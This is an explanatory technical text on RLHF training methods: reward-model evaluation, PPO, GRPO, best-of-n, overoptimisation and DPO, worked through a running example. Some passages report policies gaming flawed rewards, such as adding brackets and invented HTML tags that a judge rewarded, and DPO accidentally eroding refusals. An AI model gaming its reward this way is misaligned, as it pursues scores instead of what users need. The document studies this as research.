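The questions with several right answers also test the size of the gaps between scores. For example, "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers. A good reward model should score all seven above every wrong answer, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones. Otherwise training would push the policy towards one particular colour more strongly than towards being correct.

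*RewardBench 2* also provides evidence that reward models inherit from the models they are built on. In mathematics, reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct beat ones ten times larger built on Llama 3.1 and Tülu 3, whichever preference data they were trained on. Reward models built on different post-trained versions of the same Llama base model also differed, so a reward model can inherit from post-training as well as from pretraining.

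A benchmark is useful to developers if its scores predict how well a reward model will work. RewardBench 2 scores are good predictors for best-of-n selection. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 responses per prompt, and the correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the chosen responses was 0.87.

The link is much weaker for reinforcement learning. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, had already found that, among the top reward models, higher scores on the first RewardBench went with worse results after RLHF. Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models on a Tülu 3 policy. Very poor reward models gave poor policies, but those scoring from about 50 to 68 on their benchmark gave policies of similar quality. Some of the highest-scoring reward models gave poor results because they had started from a different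 model than the policy or had been trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. Weakening the KL penalty did not fix this. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

Accuracy also does not show whether a reward model has good reasons for its choices. This is easiest to check in generative reward models, which write a critique of both responses before naming a winner. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared these critiques with ones people had written for the same pairs. In 20–30% of the cases where a model named the right winner, its critique made a false claim or focused on a minor detail and missed the main fault. The figure was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro but 44% for one 7-billion-parameter model. A model can choose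 correctly despite poor reasoning because a guess between two options is right half the time, whereas in mathematics a wrong method seldom leads to the right answer. A language model judged how well the critiques matched, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But when the researchers also rewarded agreement with the human critiques during training, the models became better at picking the winner.

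Accuracy also ignores how far apart the scores are, because it counts only their order. If the responses that the current policy is likely to write all score nearly the same, the policy has little to learn from. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) call the variance of these scores reward variance. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, they proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the reward variance to the power of −1/3. Cutting the variance a thousandfold therefore raises this minimum time tenfold, however accurate the reward model is.

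A reward model that scores the lightning answers 1.01 for A, 1 for B and −1 for C ranks them correctly. If a policy writes C half the time and A and B a quarter of the time each, the variance of the scores is about 1, and training will quickly remove the nonsense. If the policy has already stopped writing C and gives A and B equally often, the variance is 0.000025, and the same reward model barely moves the policy from the false answer to the true one. How effective a reward model is in training therefore depends on the policy being trained, and a benchmark with a fixed set of responses cannot measure this.

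Some of the proofs assume a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each response, but experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters agreed with the theory. In some experiments, training with a less accurate reward model that had higher variance produced a better policy than training directly on the true reward.

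## Policy optimisation and the penalty for drift

Once developers have a reward model, they must decide how strongly to train the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly. If the training is too weak, the preference data hardly change the language model's behaviour, and if it is too strong, the language model learns to write whatever the reward model overrates. The classic recipe controls this strength with the KL penalty, and a short formula describes the policy that perfect training would produce.

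### The objective and its optimum

For a given prompt, policy optimisation tries to maximise

J(π) = (average score of responses from π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the policy, π_ref is the reference model, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

The sum runs over all possible responses y. The log-ratio measures how much more likely the policy is than the reference model to write y, and the divergence averages this log-ratio over the policy's own responses. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. It increases only a little when the policy stops writing a response, but a lot when the policy often writes one to which the reference model assigned a very low probability.

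The best policy follows from some rearranging. Both terms of J are averages over the policy's responses, so they fit into one sum:

J(π) = Σ π(y) · [r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

Writing r(y) as β log exp(r(y)/β) moves the score inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / [π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)])

The expression in square brackets is not yet a probability distribution, because it need not add up to 1. Let Z be its sum over all responses, and define

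π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Then J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the result as tilting the reference policy towards high-reward responses. Direct preference methods start from the same formula.

In the lightning example, the reward model scored the true answer A at 1, the false but popular answer B at 2, and the nonsense answer C at −1. Suppose the reference model produces them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At β = 1 the weights are 0.6 × e¹ = 1.63, 0.3 × e² = 2.22 and 0.1 × e⁻¹ = 0.04. Dividing each weight by their sum, 3.88, gives probabilities of 0.42, 0.57 and 0.01. The table repeats the calculation for other values of β.

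| β | A (true) | B (false, popular) | C (nonsense) | Average score | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 1.37 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.01 | 1.55 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.00 | 1.79 | 0.53 |
| Approaching 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 1.20 |

The reference model supplies the candidates. If it never writes some excellent fourth answer, that answer keeps a probability of zero whatever its score. The reward supplies the direction, and only the gaps between scores count:

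π*(B) / π*(A) = [π_ref(B) / π_ref(A)] · exp((r(B) − r(A)) / β)

The unknown constant that each prompt adds to its scores therefore cancels out. At β = 1, the exponential is the labellers' odds of preferring B to A, about 2.7 to 1. The reference model writes B half as often as A, so the optimal policy writes B about 1.36 times as often as A.

β sets the strength of the pressure, but its value means little on its own, because doubling every score has exactly the same effect as halving β. Developers usually find a good value by trial. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports values between 0.005 and 0.1 for four small models.

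The formula also shows why it is risky to blame the reward model alone for a finished model's behaviour. Suppose a different SFT run had produced a reference model that gave B 60% of the time and A 30%. With the same reward model and β = 1, the optimal policy would give the false answer 84% of the time instead of 57%.

### How PPO approaches the optimum

Nobody can compute Z for a real language model, since the sum would run over every possible text. PPO instead moves the policy towards the optimum in small steps, using samples. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) sets out the general loop, which for a language model works like this:

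1. **Sampling.** The current policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, and the program records the probability of each token.
2. **Scoring.** The program usually credits the reward model's score to the final token. It charges the KL penalty token by token, as β times the difference between the token's log-probability under the policy and under the reference model.
3. **Advantage.** A second network, the value model, predicts how much net reward (score minus penalty) the policy will collect from each point in the response onwards. The advantage measures how much better or worse things turned out than predicted.
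4. **Update.** Training makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely, often in several passes over the same batch.
5. **Value model.** Training also adjusts the value model's predictions towards the rewards that the policy actually received. The loop then starts again with fresh samples.

At the start of training the policy is identical to the reference model, so there is no penalty and the average reward in the lightning example is 1.1. If the value model predicts this correctly, B has an advantage of 0.9, A of −0.1 and C of −2.1. The probability of A, the true answer, starts to fall at the first step because A scores slightly below average.

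As B becomes more common, its penalty grows and its net reward, r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), falls. At the optimum for β = 1, the net reward is 1.36 for all three answers, so every advantage is zero and the policy stops changing.

The "proximal" in PPO refers to a limit on each update. Let ρ be a token's new probability divided by its probability when the policy sampled it. PPO maximises the average of

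min(ρ · advantage, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · advantage)

where "clip" replaces any value outside the range with the nearest end of it. With ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage earns nothing more once its probability has risen by 20%. According to *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced the method, updates would otherwise be excessively large. Taking the minimum removes the gain from overshooting but keeps the full cost of moving in the wrong direction.

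Clipping restrains the policy only relative to its own recent version, so a long series of small steps can still take it far from where it started. The KL penalty is measured against a frozen model and grows as the policy moves away from that model.

### Methods without a value model

The value model is often as large as the policy, and its predictions are poor early in training. Many developers now drop it and use REINFORCE, a 1992 algorithm that scales the update from each response by that response's reward minus a baseline. The baseline can be any number that doesn't depend on the response, and a good one makes the updates less noisy.

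A simple way to get a baseline is to sample several responses to the same prompt. In the leave-one-out version (RLOO), which *Back to Basics* (2024) applied to human feedback, each response's baseline is the average score of the others. Suppose the policy writes B, A, A and C, with scores of 2, 1, 1 and −1. The three responses other than B average 0.33, so B's advantage is 1.67. Each A gets 0.33 and C gets −2.33. The true answer, A, now has a positive advantage because the group contains a bad response, C. In a group of B, A, A and A, its advantage would be negative.

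Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, subtracts the whole group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. For B, A, A and C this gives 1.15, 0.23, 0.23 and −1.61. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping and originally kept the KL penalty. A later variant, Dr. GRPO, leaves out the division by the standard deviation. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that Dr. GRPO with one update per batch is REINFORCE with the group average as its baseline.

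These methods usually give every token in a response the same advantage, so they do not separate the sentences that raised the score from those that didn't. This may not matter much for benchmark results. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) trained the same 9-billion-parameter model with both PPO and GRPO. With the same 32-billion-parameter reward model and four samples per prompt, the average score on five tests was 53.5 for PPO and 53.6 for GRPO. But GRPO moved the policy further from the SFT model and lengthened its responses more.

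### Why a real run differs from the ideal

The formula for π* covers every possible response and assumes that training continues until no further improvement is possible. A real run uses a limited number of samples and usually stops after a few passes over the prompts. If the policy produces a good response once in a million attempts, the run will probably never sample it and so cannot directly make it more likely. The same network produces every response, so making an answer about lightning more likely can change answers to unrelated prompts. The final policy depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and the clipping as well as on β.

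Experiments with reference resets show how much the path of training can affect the final policy. A reset replaces the frozen reference model with the current policy partway through training. In the ideal case, each reset multiplies the reference distribution by another factor of exp(r/β), so the optimum after i rounds is the same as for a single round with β/i. If real training followed this formula, resets would have no advantage over a smaller β.

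Ackermann and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, using a large reward model in place of human judges. A 1-billion-parameter policy beat the reference summaries 62.2% of the time with a fixed reference model and 78.1% of the time with resets. No fixed value of β matched the result with resets. The size of the effect varies between models, and one of the other three showed no gain, but the ideal formula cannot explain the gains that do occur.

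Low reward variance also slows training in practice, because advantages are differences between scores and shrink when the scores are close together. Razin and colleagues proved that the higher-order derivatives of the objective shrink too, so training doesn't soon speed up.

The main experiment trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against several reward models and one "ground truth" reward, which was a strong reward model. It also included an altered version of the ground truth that ranked every pair correctly but gave scores that barely differed. The policy improved more slowly with this perfectly accurate version than with reward models that ranked only about two thirds of the policy's own pairs correctly. Across the reward models, the correlation between initial reward variance and the gain in true reward after one pass was 0.83. The correlation for accuracy was −0.40, although the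 altered version accounts for much of the negative result. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

The less accurate reward models lost their advantage in longer runs, where the true reward levelled off sooner than it did under the more accurate ones and sometimes fell. High variance speeds up training, but how good the final policy is depends on the reward model's accuracy.

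Reward variance can also disappear during training. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, observed that late in a run the responses in a group become more alike and the reward model gives them nearly identical scores. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which enlarges these small gaps and the noise in the scores equally.

### Best-of-n as optimisation without training

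Best-of-n selection draws n samples from the policy and returns the one the reward model scores highest, without changing the policy's weights. In the lightning example, the system returns B whenever at least one sample is B, which happens with probability 1 − 0.7ⁿ. With two samples, the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.48, 0.51 and 0.01, close to the optimum at β = 1. With four samples, they are 0.24, 0.76 and 0.00, close to the optimum at β = 0.5.

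When samples almost never tie in score, the divergence of best-of-n from the reference model is log n − (n − 1)/n. This grows slowly, from 0.6 at n = 4 to 5.9 at n = 1,000, while the compute needed for each answer grows in proportion to n. Low reward variance does not harm best-of-n, because the method uses only the ranking of the scores. Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for best-of-n.

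Best-of-n is also a useful yardstick for training. Hou and colleagues found that PPO improved results on reasoning tests considerably less than best-of-n did with the same reward models. The reward models could pick out better responses than PPO trained the policy to produce, so at least part of the shortfall came from the optimiser.

### Overoptimisation needs both an imperfect score and pressure

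Suppose the true answer A is worth 1 to the user, the false answer B is worth 0, and the nonsense answer C, which does harm, is worth −4. The reference policy then has an average quality of 0.20. Quality rises to 0.40 at β = 2, mostly because the policy writes nonsense less often, then falls to 0.38 at β = 1, 0.21 at β = 0.5, and zero as β approaches 0. The reward model's average score rises throughout, from 1.10 to 2, so the fall in quality is an example of overoptimisation.

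The harm in this example requires both inaccurate scores and enough optimisation pressure. If the scores matched the answers' real worth, more pressure could only raise quality. With a very large β, the policy would stay at the reference, so B's inflated score would have no effect.

Rare errors in the reward model's scores can stay hidden until β, the weight on the drift penalty, is lowered. For example, the reference model might write a certain garbled response once in a million attempts, and the reward model might mistakenly score it at 5. The optimal policy would then produce that response with probability 0.004% at β = 1, 0.1% at β = 0.5 and 91% at β = 0.2. A developer who tested the policy only at the first two settings would hardly notice the error.

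Ackermann and colleagues came close to varying the two components separately. They used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems. In some runs a program checked the answer, while in others a small language model that could see the correct answer graded the response from 1 to 5. The table gives the percentage of test problems the policy solved after training. Before training, it solved 37.5%.

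| Source of the reward | No KL penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Program that checks the answer | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Small language model as judge | 1.9% | 55.5% |

Without a penalty, the accurate reward worked well, but the flawed one nearly destroyed the model's ability to solve the problems. The KL penalty prevented most of the damage. These results come from single runs, but a smaller policy trained three times in each condition showed a milder version of the pattern. The penalty lowered that policy's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2% when the program checked the answers, and raised it from 20.7% to 24.2% when the model judged them. Some policies added large numbers of brackets and invented HTML tags, which the judge rewarded. A language-model judge differs from a reward model trained on human preferences, but it is imperfect in the same relevant way.

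### Measuring the rise and fall

The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used most of these to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

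The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two simple curves fitted the gold score:

- best-of-n: d · (a − b · d)
- reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

Here a describes the early gain and b describes how quickly it wears off, and each method has its own values. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b, and the reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so they could be optimised further before the curve peaked. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement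 learning curve also fits direct preference methods.

Reinforcement learning produced a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. The same divergence can therefore reflect very different amounts of optimisation under two methods, so comparing them at equal KL is not a fair test of which overoptimises more.

Gao and colleagues distinguish several causes. If the proxy score were the gold score plus well-behaved random noise, selecting for a high proxy score would partly select for noise that happened to raise it. The gold score would then rise less than the proxy score, but it would never fall. They attribute the fall mainly to the policy producing responses outside the range on which the proxy was trained. For example, if longer answers were always better within that range, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

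The set-up cannot detect the fault in the lightning example, because the labellers themselves prefer the false answer. The gold model stands in for the labellers, so a shift from A to B would count as a success. Gao and colleagues name this gap between labels and what people really want as their main limitation. The measured curves therefore show only part of the overoptimisation that could occur in a deployed model.

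### What the KL penalty achieves

Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments without a KL penalty because it seemed to bring no benefit. At a given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, so adding it had an effect similar to stopping the run early. They warned that this result might depend heavily on their settings.

Later results are more favourable to the penalty. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter chat models and stopped each run at its best point. The win rate against reference responses was 26.3% before reinforcement learning, 44.2% after training with no penalty, and 52.8% with the KL penalty. Their alternative, which reached 59.2%, penalises the size of the gradient instead of the distance from the reference, on the theory that reward models tend to be wrong at sharp peaks in the score, where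 a small change in the response makes a big difference. The language model that judged the win rates also supplied the preference labels, so these figures again don't measure faults in the labels.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the KL penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it limits how far a bad score can move the policy but doesn't correct the score. For the same reason, developers can often drop the penalty when a program checks the answers, as GLM-5's developers did in their reasoning stage. Dropping it is riskier when the score is a learned estimate of human preferences. The penalty also affects how varied the responses are.

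### Keeping the reward model accurate as the policy moves

If overoptimisation happens because the policy's responses move away from those the reward model was trained on, another remedy is to retrain the reward model on new comparisons of the current policy's responses, as Meta did for Llama 2. Gao and colleagues calculated, but did not test, that splitting the same total drift into k rounds, each with a new reward model, would add b · d · log k to the final gold score if a and b stayed the same throughout.

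In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) try to correct the reward model without collecting new labels. They argue that even unlimited comparisons of the SFT model's responses would not solve the problem, because a reward model cannot match human preferences everywhere. Training fits it best to responses like those in the data, and the policy then moves away from them. Their method pauses the run and retrains the reward model on the old pairs, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy is likely to write. Each pair's weight is the policy's probability of writing both responses divided by the SFT model's probability of writing both.

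On the Reddit summaries, two rounds of retraining raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate from 62.9% with ordinary PPO to 73.6%. It is unclear how much of this gain came from the reweighting, because the method also moves the reference model to the current policy at each round. In a separate single-run comparison, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, while the full method reached 71.7%. The researchers also had to raise the weights to the power 0.001 to keep training stable, which made them nearly equal.

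Huang and colleagues update the reward model continuously instead. Their version takes the policy's hidden states as an extra input, and after each step a small part of the reward model trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses in each group. Adding this method to RLOO raised win rates on a chat benchmark by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points. It can help the reward model keep up with a changing policy, but it adds no information about what people prefer, because the labels for the new pairs come from the reward model's own scores. It therefore probably wouldn't correct a confident mistake such as B's high score.

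### How much the preference data can support

In September 2026, a new scaling law connected the amount of preference data to the amount of pressure it can bear. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat responses as having normally distributed true quality with standard deviation σ. They proved that no method using M comparisons and a KL budget of K can raise average quality by more than

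σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Whichever of the two quantities is smaller sets the limit. When K is the smaller, more data cannot raise the limit, and when the data term is smaller, a larger budget only adds room for overoptimisation. The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

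Extra data raises the best achievable gold score slowly, because the gain depends on the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. To test this, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained small proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gold score grew almost linearly with the square root of log M, which explained 99.2% of the variation for the smallest proxy. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the exact shape remains uncertain, but the results rule out growth in proportion to M, which explained only 57%. If the gain is proportional to the square root of log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by about 40%.

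They tested the law with best-of-n sampling and by reweighting 8,192 samples per prompt by exp(r/β), which approximates the ideal optimum directly. They did not train a policy, so the law describes what the data can support but does not show how much of that PPO or GRPO would reach.

Larger policies don't seem to gain more from a given reward model. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one started higher and gained less. Both reached their best gold score at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Hou and colleagues compared larger policies using a fixed 32-billion-parameter reward model, and found that the average gain on reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9% for one with 200 billion.

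Hou and colleagues suspect that errors in the reward model limit the larger policies, though these policies may also have had less left to learn. The reward model was trained on correct answers as well as human preferences, and they measured the decline on mathematics, code and science questions, so the decline may not carry over to tone or helpfulness. Within single runs, they also saw the reward rise steadily while test results levelled off early, so a rising reward is poor evidence that a policy is still improving.

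## Direct preference methods

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) merges reward modelling and policy optimisation into a single stage. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) began with the formula for the best policy under the KL penalty, given any set of scores. They inverted it to find the scores for which a given policy would be best. Each policy therefore defines a reward function, which training can fit to the preference labels.

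### Deriving the loss

For a given prompt, the optimal policy is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Dividing by π_ref(y), taking logarithms and multiplying by β gives the score:

r(y) = β log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so β log Z, which nobody can compute, cancels:

P(y_w beats y_l) = σ(β log(π*(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β log(π*(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)))

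The last step replaces the unknown π* with the policy in training, π, and makes the labellers' recorded choices as probable as possible:

loss = −average of log σ(β log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)))

This is the reward model's loss from the classic recipe, with the implicit reward, β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), in place of the score. The implicit reward is positive for responses that the policy is more likely to generate than the reference model is, and negative for those it is less likely to generate.

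The lightning example shows that the two routes agree. The table gives the optimal policy at β = 1 and the implicit reward that follows from it.

| Response | Reference | Optimum at β = 1 | Implicit reward | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (true) | 0.60 | 0.42 | −0.36 | 1 |
| B (false, popular) | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 2 |
| C (nonsense) | 0.10 | 0.0095 | −2.36 | −1 |

The implicit rewards for B and A differ by exactly 1, so the DPO formula correctly predicts that labellers choose B 73% of the time. Every implicit reward is lower than the reward model's score by the constant log Z, which is 1.36.

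*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proved that DPO and the classic objective share an optimum even when labellers do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, as long as some finite set of scores fits the labels best. The proof compares ideal solutions, not what a real network learns from limited data.

DPO needs no separate reward model, no value model and no sampling during training. For each preference pair, the program computes the probabilities of the two fixed responses under the policy and the reference model. DPO still uses preference data, a reference model and β, which sets how strongly training penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model.

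### What each update does

For one pair, training moves the policy's weights in the direction

β · σ(r̂(y_l) − r̂(y_w)) · [∇ log π(y_w) − ∇ log π(y_l)]

where r̂ is the implicit reward. The bracket pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down. The factor in front of it is the probability that the implicit rewards currently give to the wrong outcome. It is one half at the start, when the policy equals the reference model, and shrinks as the policy learns the pair, just as in reward model training. When Rafailov and colleagues left this weighting out, the language model could degenerate.

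At the optimum in the lightning example, pairs that B won have a weight of 0.27, and pairs that A won have a weight of 0.73. B won 73% of the pairs and A won 27%, so the two pushes cancel and the policy does not change.

### What the pairs leave open

If the dataset contains many comparisons of A with B but none that involve C, the loss depends only on how likely B is relative to A, and every policy that writes B 1.36 times as often as A minimises it. The optimum in the table does this, but so does a policy that gives A a probability of 0.042, B 0.058 and C 0.90. Its log-ratios are about −2.65 for A and −1.65 for B, which are still 1 apart, so the loss is just as low even though both answers have become rarer and the policy writes nonsense 90% of the time.

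Azar and colleagues give a similar example with three responses, where only two are labeled and the problem has infinitely many solutions. Comparing A with C would make the solution unique here, but a real prompt has an enormous number of possible responses, and a preference dataset usually contains only two of them.

A reward model trained on the same pairs would also have no labels for C and might score it badly wrong. But PPO samples from the policy, so the KL penalty would count against a policy that often wrote C. Its divergence from the reference model would be 1.77, compared with 0.19 for the optimum. DPO never samples C, so it never penalizes the policy for writing it. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this by proving that the same DPO loss also follows from an objective whose penalty covers only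 the responses in the dataset. If some response outside the dataset scores at least as high as those in it, the best policy under that objective gives every response in the dataset at most 37% of its reference probability.

The solution that training reaches depends on the network. If the policy had a separate adjustable number for each response, DPO would raise B's number, lower A's by the same amount and leave C's unchanged. Starting from the reference model, the policy would end with probabilities of about 0.38 for A, 0.52 for B and 0.10 for C. This is harmless, although the full optimum would reduce C to 0.01. In a real language model, all responses share the same weights, so training on A and B also changes the probability of C.

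### Likelihood displacement

During DPO, the probability of the chosen response often falls, while that of the rejected response falls faster. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect "likelihood displacement". They call it benign if the probability moves to responses about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

In their simplest experiment, the researchers gave a model one prompt containing a statement and asked for a one-word answer saying whether it agreed. They trained three small models this way, first with a short round of SFT on the preferred word and then with DPO on a single preference pair. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten prompts, and the opposite answer, "Yes", was among the words that gained most. When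 they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but variants such as lowercase "yes" took its place, a benign change.

The cause lies in how a language model turns its hidden state into probabilities. Each token has its own list of numbers, and the model scores a token by how well that list lines up with the hidden state. A DPO step moves the hidden state in the direction of the chosen token's list minus the rejected token's list. For example, suppose "No" is chosen over "Never", and one of the numbers stands for agreement, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. Subtracting −2 from −1 gives +1, so the step moves the hidden state towards agreement. This raises the score of "Yes" by one unit and lowers "No" by one and "Never" by two. "No" has gained on "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" has gained on both.

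Whatever the two responses have in common largely cancels in the subtraction, so displacement should be worst for similar pairs. For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = H(y_w) · H(y_l) − H(y_w) · H(y_w)

where H(y) is the sum of the model's hidden states over the response. They sorted a public preference dataset by this score, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and trained on each group separately. The higher the group's score, the more the probability of the chosen responses fell, for all three models. In the lowest-scoring groups it rose. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, an earlier suggestion, did not predict the effect.

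The same mechanism can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues had two chat models each write two responses to every prompt in an unsafe set, and labelled refusals as better. The models were already fairly cautious, so for over 70% of the prompts both responses were refusals. DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. What the labels rewarded cannot explain the drop, because whenever a pair contained a refusal and a harmful answer, the label favoured the refusal.

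This makes DPO's practical success seem puzzling. Im, Danieli and colleagues partly explain it in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026). They compared each token's log-probability before and after DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Most changes were between −2.5 and 2.5, but the largest drop within a response was typically around −10, which makes that token about 22,000 times less likely. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a few such drops can make the whole response far less likely while the model still writes similar text.

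### Remedies for displacement

One remedy adds an SFT term to the loss, which rewards the policy for giving the chosen response a high probability, regardless of the rejected response's probability. According to *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026), DPO-Positive stops the chosen response's probability from falling. The paper's own method, Gate-DPO, weakens the gradient that lowers a rejected response's probability once that response is already very unlikely.

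Other approaches change the data. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. This prevented the fall in refusals and raised the refusal rate more than an added SFT term did. However, discarding similar pairs can remove useful examples, since two good answers that differ in one respect can teach a fine distinction. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) argues for keeping difficult pairs and reports that its method for training on them, MixDPO, beat both DPO-Positive and an added SFT term.

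Im and colleagues address the missing constraint itself. They add a penalty on changes in the total probability of the two responses:

λ · (log[(π(y_w) + π(y_l)) / (π_ref(y_w) + π_ref(y_l))])²

In the lightning example, this penalty is zero only if A and B together keep their original 90%. It selects the policy that fits the pairs and assigns 0.38 to A, 0.52 to B and 0.10 to C. The penalty keeps nonsense from becoming more likely but cannot make it less likely, because the data contain nothing about C. In practice, the penalty uses probabilities adjusted for length. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it raised scores on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark judged by a language model, by more than 20% in relative terms, and general benchmark scores by more than 9%.

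Pipano and colleagues replace the KL divergence with a different measure of distance. The resulting loss, SquaredPO, resembles DPO but divides β by π(y)/π_ref(y) for each response. If the chosen response becomes half as likely as it was under the reference model, its β doubles, which discourages a further drop. In their tests, SquaredPO reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO. None of these fixes has become standard, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (September 2026) still calls displacement a critical issue for direct methods.

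### One-sided labels and IPO

DPO has a separate weakness when every label on a pair agrees. The best score gap for a pair is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of labellers who choose the winner, and it grows without limit as p approaches 1. DPO divides this gap by β to get the gap between the two log-ratios, so that gap also becomes infinite, whatever the value of β. The ideal policy therefore gives the losing response zero probability, however strong the penalty is meant to be.

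Most preference datasets have one label per pair, so the observed share is 100% even if only 73% of labellers would agree. Matching that share exactly requires an infinite reward gap between the two responses, both in DPO and in a separate reward model. Azar and colleagues argue that in practice developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores moderate and the KL penalty effective. DPO loses this accidental protection because it has no separate reward model, though stopping training early restores some of it.

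Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Azar and colleagues proposed, changes what the policy maximises. In the classic objective, the reward amounts to the log-odds of winning, which have no upper limit. IPO uses the probability of winning, which cannot exceed 1. With h for the gap between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, the loss becomes

loss = average of (h − 1/(2β))²

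For each label, DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and rejected responses' log-ratios widens, while IPO's loss is lowest at a fixed gap and rises beyond it. When labellers disagree about a pair, IPO's target gap averages to (2p − 1)/(2β), where p is the share of labellers who prefer the first response. The table shows each method's target gap at β = 1.

| Share choosing B over A | DPO | IPO |
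|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 73% | 1.0 | 0.23 |
| 95% | 2.9 | 0.45 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 0.49 |
| 100% | No limit | 0.50 |

Azar and colleagues checked this on toy problems with three possible responses. When one response won all its comparisons, DPO learned to always choose it at every β they tried, while IPO stayed closer to the reference model as β rose.

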